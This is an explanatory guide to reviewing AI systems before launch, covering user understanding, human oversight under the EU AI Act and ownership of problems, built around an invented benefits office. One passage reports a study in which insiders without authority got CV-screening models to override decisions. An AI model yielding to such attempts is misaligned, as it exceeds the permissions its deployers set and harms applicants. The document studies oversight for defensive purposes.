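# Questions to ask before an AI system goes live: user understanding, human oversight and ownership of problems

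## What is a pre-deployment review, and who takes part in it?

A pre-deployment review is a structured check of an AI system before it goes live, ending in a decision to launch, launch with conditions, delay or refuse. This decision distinguishes a review from a test, which only produces a result, such as an error rate. In a review, someone with authority weighs that result with other evidence and decides whether people will start to depend on the system.

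Much of the evidence is technical and concerns accuracy, security or the handling of personal data. Other evidence concerns whether users understand what the system does and what it leaves to them, and whether the people overseeing it can notice an error and stop it. It also covers who must act when something goes wrong and who is responsible for the harm.

In an invented example, a city benefits office buys an AI system that goes through current claims and flags 200 a day for suspension. A flag takes effect unless one of five caseworkers cancels it, so a claimant's payments stop if a caseworker agrees with the flag or if no caseworker gets to it in time. However accurate the system is, an even split gives each caseworker 40 flags a day, which leaves about ten minutes a claim in a seven-hour day with no other work.

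### What counts as going live

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes two events that people often treat as one. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use, either to the organisation that will work with it or for the maker's own use. A purchased tool can therefore go live many times, first when the company starts selling it and again whenever a buyer switches it on. The seller can review the product before the first sale, but only the buyer can review what happens in its own offices, because the seller's tests can't show that this particular buyer has five caseworkers and lets flags take effect by default.

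When an organisation builds a system for itself, the first use for its intended purpose counts as putting it into service, even if the system never reaches a market. That moment is easy to miss because there is no contract to sign and no delivery date, and a prototype that one team has been trying out can become part of daily work without anyone having decided that it should. Temporary real-world testing does not count as going live if it meets the Act's conditions, but a claimant whose payments stop during a trial is affected much as they would be after launch.

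New general-purpose models go live in stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it confines a model to isolated computing environments during research and has separate safeguards for internal deployment and for external deployment. A mistake can affect more people at each successive stage, so each stage needs its own decision. An earlier episode shows why one decision at the start is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and gave users more control before it restored limited access. It could pause because it had kept the ability to withdraw access, and a reviewer can ask before any launch whether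 the same is true of the new system.

### Testing a model and reviewing a system

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is the model together with its instructions, its data, the screen where people read the output, the permissions that set who can change what, and the routine all of this fits into. A model can perform well while the system performs poorly, and a medical experiment shows how large the gap can be.

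*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 UK adults on short medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

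In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below what they achieved alone, and participants often left it out of their final answer. Tests without human participants did not reveal these problems. In several cases a model scored above 80% on medical examination questions about a scenario's conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

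The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may be a different size with current ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of a later product, ChatGPT Health, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The product advised care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. When friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The evaluation measured the product's advice and not what patients do with it, so it does not show whether the gap has narrowed.

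The system's configuration also matters. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) studied four language models that screened job applicants' CVs. They treat readiness as a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts, interface and permissions. In their experiment, an insider without the authority to override a screening decision could often get a model to do it anyway. Clearly marking in the model's input who held which permissions could cut the success rate of these attempts from about 65% to 1%, though the effect varied between models. Testing the model alone would have missed this difference because the models themselves had not changed.

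*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing the general cognitive skills of AI systems, still treats evaluation on the real workflow as critical for any system that an organisation deploys in a specific context. Without it, according to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), decision makers cannot tell whether a tool creates value or shifts the burden to another part of the work. In the benefits office, staff could save hours on finding doubtful claims, then spend those hours on appeals.

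A review can also examine the organisation that will receive the system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large national school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, as a first screening. The team had an early model within two months, then spent more than six months extending data collection to other schools, because it had to negotiate approval and access at many sites. It also needed somewhere to refer the children whom the system picked out. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Before any wider rollout, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels and formal routes for referral. Neither project had got beyond a limited pilot, and the obstacles were more institutional than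 technical. The paper, which does not present the two cases as proof of a general rule, proposes a review with outcomes such as "no-go", "pilot only" and "ready for broader deployment". These are close to the range of decisions that any useful review needs.

### The people involved

Seven roles recur in any such review. One person or organisation can hold several of them.

| Role | Part played | In the benefits office |
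|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system or puts it on the market; the AI Act's word is "provider" | The company that sold the system |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use in its own work or service | The benefits office |
| User | Works with the system or its output directly | The five caseworkers |
| Overseer | Watches the system and intervenes | The same five caseworkers |
| Affected person | Is someone about whom the system helps to decide | Each claimant |
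| Reviewer | Examines the system before launch and makes or prepares the decision | Someone the office appoints |
| Owner | Must act on a problem with the system and has the power to do so | Someone the office has yet to name |

If the city's own programmers had built the system, the city would be both developer and deployer. Under the Act, an organisation is also a provider if it has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name, so a contractor does not become the provider just by writing the code.

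The law gives these roles very unequal attention. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that users and affected persons appear in the AI Act but are not among the "actors" it defines, who are mostly businesses and public bodies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that the Act does cover affected persons located in the EU. Still, a reviewer who works only from the list of actors can overlook the caseworkers and claimants. That would be a mistake on practical grounds alone, because a claimant who never sees the system may be the only person who knows that the payment it treated as undeclared income was a loan from a sister.

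Users and overseers are easy to confuse because they are often the same people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by dividing the work into a task layer and an oversight layer. In its example of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the radiologists and emergency doctors who read scans with the tool's help are users. A senior radiologist who audits their decisions and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance are overseers. The benefits office has no oversight layer. Each caseworker sees 40 flags, one at a time, and nobody looks at all 200 together, so a pattern such as a run of flags against people with irregular wages could go unnoticed.

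### Why the three questions depend on one another

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as an organisation deliberately assigning people to monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. By their definition, oversight succeeds when it makes harm less frequent and less severe. They add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have enough control to do it.

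Suppose the caseworkers believe a flag means the system has found evidence of fraud, when it means only that the claim resembles earlier claims the office suspended. However well their cancel button works, they will leave many wrong flags in place because they treat the flag itself as evidence.

Now suppose that one caseworker understands the system perfectly and notices that it flags everybody whose employer has recently changed its name. This caseworker can cancel the flags on their own list, but the other four lists contain the same mistake, and tomorrow's will too. Only someone who can halt the system can deal with the cause. If the manager named as owner must first ask the vendor's permission, suspensions continue to take effect while the manager waits for a reply. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent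 harm". It can be worse than having no overseer, since everyone else assumes that somebody is in control. Giving the owner full power is no safer if the caseworkers can't report what they see.

A strong answer to one question therefore does not make up for a weak answer to another, and averaging them into a single score would hide the weak one. Reviewers can learn more by tracing one imagined error from the moment it appears to the person who stops it, and checking for any step where the process would fail. Not every gap has to block a launch. Legara and colleagues would treat unresolved doubt about whether data sharing is legal as a possible reason to stop, while limited training for operators might justify a pilot with tighter safeguards. By the same reasoning, a benefits office with half-trained caseworkers could perhaps begin with 20 flags a day, but it should not begin if nobody there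 could halt the system.

### Where the questions came from

The worry about overseers predates current AI and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Gaube and colleagues trace it through decades of work on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, including a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. The practice of working out whom a project will affect before approving it comes from impact assessment, and is now part of AI law. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the AI Act, explains that public authorities must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before using it. High-risk systems, which include many used in hiring or credit, are those the Act permits but regulates most strictly.

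General frameworks for managing AI risk followed. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, and the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI. Both are voluntary. The AI Act made some of these ideas legal duties, including human oversight under Article 14.

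Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first of these duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states vote, gave the delay its final approval on 29 June 2026. According to its press statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices or lifts, from 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026.

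Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Developers need the official standards because a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

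Under the European Union regulation, the new duties generally apply to a high-risk system that goes live before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office's system counts as high-risk and the city switches it on in the autumn of 2027, it could run for almost three years before these duties apply to it. Until then, it is largely up to the city whether anyone asks the three questions.

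## Do users understand what the system does and what is left to them?

What users need to understand depends mostly on how much the system does without them, so a reviewer should establish that before reading any training material. A caseworker in a benefits office, for example, could understand machine learning well and still not know that a claimant's payments stop if nobody opens a case the system has flagged. For the claimant, it matters far more that the caseworker knows this than that they understand machine learning.

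### Four roles a system can have

A system can inform, recommend, decide unless someone objects, or act. The quickest way to tell these roles apart is to ask what happens when the user does nothing.

| Role | If the user does nothing | A version for the benefits office | A likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Nothing happens | Summarises a claimant's file | The summary contains everything that matters |
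| Recommends | Nothing happens until the user decides | Suggests a suspension and waits | The suggestion is a finding |
| Decides unless someone objects | The decision takes effect | Flags a claim, and payments stop unless a caseworker cancels the flag | An unopened flag is harmless |
| Acts | The action goes ahead | Stops the payment and writes to the claimant | There is still time to prevent it |

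Users in every role need to know what the system is for, where it fails, what happens if they do nothing and how to report a fault, although the answers differ by role.

When a system only gives information, the main danger is that users will believe something false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, a customer relied on a chatbot's wrong account of the airline's bereavement fares. Users need to know which records a summary draws on, how old those records are and what the summary tends to leave out, since the summary will not show them what is missing.

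A system that makes recommendations does part of the work and leaves the rest to the user. If it reads bank records but not claimants' letters, caseworkers have to read the letters themselves, and someone needs to tell them that. Users may also assume that rejecting a bad recommendation reports the fault, but this is true only if someone reviews the rejections.

When a system's decision takes effect unless someone objects, users need to know the deadline and what counts as an objection. A caseworker who opens a flag, types "call claimant" in the notes and moves on may wrongly believe that the note has put the suspension on hold.

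Users of a system that acts need to know which actions they can't undo, how to stop it and what they have already allowed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars. It needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. One sentence in those instructions can therefore switch the agent from recommending actions to taking them, and a user who forgets that sentence will wrongly expect to be asked for approval.

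The vendor's description is a poor guide to the system's role. A company could call the benefits system "decision support" in good faith, because a caseworker can cancel any flag. A reviewer can check the description by asking what would happen if all five caseworkers were ill one day. Two hundred claimants would be on course to lose their payments, so the system is making the decisions.

### What the AI Act requires

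Three articles of the EU AI Act concern what people know about an AI system. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. Until July 2026, it required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. As amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's existing knowledge, the setting and the people they will use the system on. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies to document their training and awareness programmes but sees no need to certify anyone's competence.

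The lawmakers argued that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller businesses in particular. That is a fair argument about a law that covers everything from spam filters to surgical tools. A launch review is easier because it concerns one system and a few facts about it. The benefits office can still check whether five people know those facts under the new wording.

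The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to come with instructions that state its purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output. This covers much of what a user needs, but the list does not expressly mention what happens if the user does nothing, and the closest it comes to a route for reporting faults is the developer's contact details.

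The instructions must be "comprehensible to deployers", and the deployer is an organisation. One of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, also focuses on deployers, who should be able to comprehend the system's strengths and limitations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). In the benefits office, a procurement manager could read and understand the instructions, then file them without the caseworkers ever seeing them.

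Article 50 requires developers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. According to the European Commission's page on its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the article's duties apply from 2 August 2026. They include marking synthetic content in machine-readable form, though Lewis Silkin notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do this. People can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing when it is likely to be wrong. The duty to disclose an AI would also do little for the claimants, who never interact with the system.

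The vendor and the city could therefore meet all three duties while every caseworker believed that an unopened flag was harmless. The duties concern effort, documents and notices, so someone still has to ask people what they have understood.

### Why telling people is not enough

Carmakers faced this problem before chatbots existed. Partial driving automation steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver must keep watching the road. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a survey of people who regularly used one of three such systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three makers told drivers to watch the road, so that instruction alone can't explain the differences.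 The design, the marketing and the kinds of people who buy each car could all have contributed.

Better warnings help with part of the problem. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 US adults on using chatbots for health information. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others first worked through a set of cards, each describing a particular risk with an example conversation. Some sets focused on risks specific to health, and some also explained how language models come to produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five chatbot conversations.

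The cards lowered trust from an average of 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific sets lowered it further than the general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. The confidence score was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explaining the mechanism had no significant effect on either trust or confidence.

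The effects behind these averages differed between people. Participants who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge were more confident in their decisions if they had seen the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking were less confident with the cards than without them. The experiment measured attitudes, not the quality of decisions, and feeling less sure can be a sensible response to bad news. Even so, reviewers can expect a thorough on-screen warning to make users warier, though it may not help users identify which outputs to be wary of.

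### How people misjudge what a system tells them

In the randomised study by Bean and colleagues, chatbots named a relevant medical condition far more often on their own than when members of the public used them. *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the study, reports that the models alone also chose a correct course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

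This gap is much smaller than the one for naming conditions because the models were not very good at choosing the action. Even with perfect communication, more than four in ten choices would still have been wrong unless people had corrected the advice themselves. A system can have both a comprehension problem and an accuracy problem, and solving the comprehension problem does not make the advice more accurate.

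The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) traces the failures to three causes. People often didn't know what information the model needed, small changes in how they worded a question could produce very different answers, and the answers often mixed good and bad advice that people struggled to tell apart. Only the first is a knowledge gap that a better-informed user could close alone. Users can't compensate for a system that gives different advice for "bad headache" and "terrible headache" unless they know it does so.

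Telling good answers from bad is hard even when people only read the answers and don't converse with the system. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were either short trivia questions or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and most participants could not have answered the academic ones unaided.

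The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, a probability calculated from the model itself and not shown to participants. They scored each on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while estimates from people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. These people also overestimated how often the models were right, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions.

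A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When an explanation began with "I am not sure", people lowered their estimates of how likely the answer was to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording had matched the model's internal confidence, and found that these estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

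However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could see which answers were doubtful but did not know enough to replace them. The benefits office has an advantage, because a caseworker who knows a flag is weak can open the file and check.

The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Current models are right more often, which should shrink the overestimate on questions like these, but people may be no better at spotting the remaining errors. A reviewer should be cautious when a vendor offers fuller explanations, because these may only make users more confident in whatever the system says.

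### What Microsoft did before releasing Copilot Health

In a recent account of Copilot Health, Microsoft describes studying users before launch. The product is a part of its Copilot assistant where people can combine health questions, medical records and data from wearable devices. One risk the team identified was that users leave out important details. For example, someone might mention calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, although the two together could point to a blood clot. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, instead of relying on people to know what is relevant.

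More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assessed the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also did user research with groups from different socio-economic backgrounds to learn what people expected and to promote trust. In May 2026 it opened the product to selected US adults whose demographics matched those of the research participants.

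This is more than many products get, and the follow-up questions address the failure Bean and colleagues saw most clearly. But Microsoft reports no test of what users understood and no threshold they had to reach. Someone who rates an answer as clear may still have misread it, much as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment felt surer after a longer explanation. Trust by itself is also an odd target, since Zhou and colleagues lowered it by giving people accurate information. A review needs to establish whether users trust the product where it is reliable and not where it isn't.

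### Testing comprehension before launch

In a comprehension test, the tester describes realistic situations to the people who will use the system and asks what they would do. Asking whether they understand the system is no use, because someone who misunderstands it will say yes. Asking them to define a term is little better. The tester should show them the actual screen, describe a case and let them answer in their own words before offering any choices.

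For the benefits office, five questions would cover the essentials.

1. *The system has flagged this claim. What does that tell you?* The claim resembles others that the office suspended in the past. The flag is not evidence of fraud.
2. *It is half past four and you have nine unopened flags. What happens to those nine claimants if you go home?* Their payments stop when the deadline passes.
3. *This claimant works shifts and earns a different amount every month. How far would you rely on the flag, and what would you check?* A good answer mentions that irregular wages can produce false flags and names the record that would settle the matter.
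4. *You have cancelled six flags today, all for people whose employer has changed its name. What else do you do?* Report the pattern at once to the named owner.
5. *The housing team asks you to run its applicants through the system. What do you say?* No, because nobody has built or tested it for housing applications.

The participants should resemble the eventual users, including the newest recruit, the part-timer and whoever covers for holidays. People who helped choose the system know too much about it to represent them. AI-generated stand-ins are a poor substitute, because the simulated patients' results in Bean and colleagues' study only weakly tracked those of real people. The Vector Institute's *Principles in Action Playbook*, a list of pre-launch questions from a Canadian research institute, suggests an interactive practice scenario to show new users the product's value. Including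 a case that the system gets wrong would make this exercise a test as well.

The office should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test, because once it has paid for the system and announced a launch date, three correct answers out of five can start to seem good enough. An average score would also hide which questions caseworkers missed, and a caseworker who misses only the second will let payments stop without knowing it. At 40 flags a day, that caseworker handles 200 in a working week. The office could reasonably require all five caseworkers to answer the first two questions correctly and at least four of them to answer each of the others correctly.

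When a system has thousands of users, the team has to test a sample of them, and a small sample can leave a lot of uncertainty. If 20 randomly chosen users all answer a question correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 60 out of 60 answer correctly, that limit falls to about 5%. Small groups are still good for finding problems. If four of the first six people misread a button, the team can stop the test and change the button.

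When people fail the test, the office should first look for faults in the design. Suppose three of the five caseworkers think an unopened flag is harmless. The screen could show "Payment stops at 5 pm today unless you cancel" beside each name. The office would then test again with different scenarios, preferably on caseworkers from another team, because the first five have learned the answers.

Passing a test of understanding shows that users know what to do when asked in a quiet room, but not that they will do it after reviewing dozens of flags in a day. People can also defer to a system even when they know it makes mistakes, a tendency called automation bias.

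### What claimants need in order to contest a decision

Claimants need to know different things than caseworkers do. They need to know that the office has made a decision, that a system played a part in it, which facts it relied on, and how to object and by what deadline. They also need to know whether payments continue while an objection is being considered, because someone who can't pay the rent may accept any outcome that comes quickly.

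The facts behind the decision matter most. The claimant whose sister lent her money knows that the payment was a loan, but she has no reason to mention it unless she learns that the office counted it as income. She will know what to dispute if the letter reads "we counted the €400 you received on 3 March as income", but she will have to guess if it refers only to "an irregularity in your claim".

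Under the AI Act, deployers of many high-risk systems will have to tell people that they are subject to the system's use, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The explanation has to come from someone who can connect the system's output to the individual case. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, makes this point in *Prepare implementers to deploy your AI system*, its guidance for organisations whose staff make decisions with AI support. A system's results are based on patterns across a population, so staff must work out how far they apply to each person. The reasons staff give should be clear enough for the people affected, especially the most vulnerable, to assess.

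An explanation of how machine learning works is probably the least useful thing to put in the letter. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, explaining the mechanism did not help people decide when to rely on AI, although contesting a decision is a different task. The office can test the letter much as it tests the screen. It can give people who have claimed benefits before a draft containing a deliberate factual mistake, and ask them what is wrong, what they would send in and by what date. If they can't answer, the right to object is of little practical use to them.

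### Can training make up for a confusing design?

A vendor whose system fails the test may propose another day of training instead of a new screen. Training is often cheaper and faster, and caseworkers can learn some things only through training, such as how shift work affects monthly income, or when to set aside a statistical pattern because of something a claimant said on the phone.

The ICO recommends training staff to understand the system's limits and to avoid both relying on it too much and dismissing it out of distrust. It also warns that staff may defer to a system because they fear being held responsible for disagreeing with it. Zhou and colleagues' results give some support for training, since the people who gained confidence from detailed risk information were those who already knew more about AI. But the experiment did not train anyone, so it can't show that a course would have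 the same effect.

Training, however, reaches only the people who attend. Staff leave, temporary workers arrive mid-week, and the vendor may change the system after the course. Claimants and users of a public chatbot won't attend a course, so the design is the only thing anyone can improve for them.

Changing the system can also solve a problem that would otherwise require teaching every user. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports a small demonstration with three models and four scripted patients, who opened with vague complaints such as a sore leg. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short standing instruction to ask about urgent signs first, this happened in none of the 12.

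The change improved the order of the conversation without requiring patients to learn anything, but it did not fully solve the problem. One of the scripted patients was vomiting and had skipped an insulin dose, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication. Four invented cases also can't show how often real patients would benefit.

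A reviewer can use the pattern of wrong answers to choose between changing the screen and training users. If most people get the same question wrong, the screen is probably misleading them, and training would have to correct the misunderstanding for every new recruit. If one person struggles with several questions, training that person makes more sense. If the vendor insists on training alone, the office can repeat the test a month later and include someone who joined after the course.

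Some misunderstandings would stop mattering if the system had a different role. If a flag lapsed when nobody opened it, a caseworker who thought unopened flags were harmless would be right. The office would then keep paying some doubtful claims for longer, and it would have to decide whether that is worse than stopping payments to people whose files nobody has read.

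## What does a person need in order to intervene?

A caseworker in the benefits office may know that payments will stop at five o'clock but be unable to prevent it. To intervene, they need a cancel button, the records that would show a flag is wrong, enough time to read them, and a manager who won't hold cancelled flags against them. A demonstration of the software will show a reviewer only the button.

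### The five abilities in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor its operation, including detecting anomalies. Since no caseworker sees all 200 flags, a daily count of flags by employer or type of income would probably help more than a longer manual.

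People overseeing an AI system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. This is a strange requirement for a product, because the developer can display a reminder but can't control whether anyone takes it in. It is also a weak one, since people can know about the bias and still have it.

A person must be able to interpret the output correctly. If a flag has a score of 80, a caseworker needs to know whether that means an 80% chance that something is wrong with the claim, or only that the claim looks more like previously suspended claims than 80% of claims do.

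To intervene, a person must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These options have different effects. Disregarding a recommendation is harmless if nothing happens without a human decision, but in the benefits office, a flag takes effect if the caseworker disregards it. The caseworker has to override it before the deadline or reverse it afterwards, and a reversal helps the claimant only if it also restores the money.

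Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Developers can build measures for all this into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A caseworker with twenty years in benefits law is competent but may have had no training on this system. A newly trained temp may lack the authority to cancel a flag without a supervisor's signature. Neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have, but a reviewer can reasonably count time as part of the necessary support.

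Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick faces out of a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not specify whether people must approve each output or only be able to step in.

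### What makes an overseer effective

An overseer can have all five abilities on paper and still fail to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that people reliably reduce risk only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* is the power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world, here the claimant's payment. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which actions would help. *Self-control* is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which someone exhausted or very bored may lack. *Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role, so the overseer has to want to reduce the risk.

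An office can believe it has given people causal power when it hasn't. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work. The cancel button in the benefits office would be a pseudo-option if it changed the caseworker's screen while the payments department worked from a list exported that morning. A reviewer can find out by cancelling a test flag and checking whether the money goes out.

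On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This is awkward for employers, because if an office gives a caseworker 3 minutes for a check that takes 12, the lack of time makes the oversight ineffective and also weakens the moral case for blaming the caseworker. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may differ.

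An experiment involving a drone crash gives this link some support. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These are perceptions, so they don't show that a meaningful choice would have led to fewer accidents.

Ordinary working arrangements can undermine the four conditions. Time pressure can prevent an overseer from reading the file or, in extreme cases, from pressing the button in time. Having to justify decisions may make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after every override may avoid overriding. The benefits office could reduce this imbalance by also asking caseworkers to justify a sample of the flags they leave in place. It should also check their targets, because a caseworker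 whose manager rewards savings has a reason to leave doubtful flags in place.

The order in which people see information matters too. A judge who sees a high risk score may pay more attention to the facts that fit it. Overseers may judge an output better if they form their own view of the case first. Making people think for a while before they decide seems to reduce the effect, although it also makes them like the system less.

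Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but separate the overseer's capability from the feasibility of intervening. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility depends on whether a suitable action is available, how often people would have to take it, and how much effort, cost and risk it involves. All five caseworkers may be capable of cancelling a wrong flag, but it may not be feasible for each of them to check 40 flags properly. Giving them fewer flags would solve that problem, but more training would not.

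Monitoring can also fail because information is unavailable, or because overseers don't notice it or misinterpret it. Suppose an employer has changed its name and the system treats the new name as a second job. The old name might be missing from the caseworker's screen, or it might appear only on the fourth tab, where it is easy to miss. Even if the old name is clearly visible, the caseworker may make the same mistake as the system. An office that records only "caseworker missed the error" won't know which of these problems to fix.

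Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting or halting individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together and changing the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties, for example by requiring someone to retrain a model. People in one layer can pass a problem to another, so a caseworker who keeps seeing the same mistake should be able to report it to someone who can have the system changed. In the benefits office, nobody is assigned to receive such reports.

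The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Discovering this before launch is useful, but it doesn't show that organisations using the template prevent more harm. The two frameworks also share some authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each condition is enough, so a reviewer has to judge that for each system.

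### Approving, watching and supervising in aggregate

People often use "human in the loop" for any arrangement that includes a person, but specialists use narrower terms. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a human *in* the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, a human *on* the loop supervises and steps in when necessary, and a human *in command* decides how the system works at a high level.

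Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, based on whether the process could produce its result without the person. The person is a gate if it couldn't, and a switch if it could but the person is able to change or prevent the result. A system that waits for approval has a gate, and one that gives people a limited time to object has a switch. A well-known scale of automation places these two arrangements next to each other, as if the difference between them were small.

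Caseworkers at the benefits office can cancel a flag, which otherwise takes effect. As a result, the outcome is the same whether a caseworker reads a file and rightly leaves the flag alone or never looks at it. Unless the software records which files people opened and for how long, nobody can later tell which happened.

| Arrangement | What people do | When it is possible | What happens when they are overloaded |
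|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each case | Confirm every output before it takes effect | They have time to check every case, and waiting does little harm | Cases queue, or people approve them unread |
| Watching a running system | Let outputs take effect unless they step in | Errors are visible before they do harm, and people can act in time | Errors take effect |
| Supervising in aggregate | Look for patterns across many cases and change the system | Records are good enough to show a pattern, and the office can put individual errors right later | The same fault continues |

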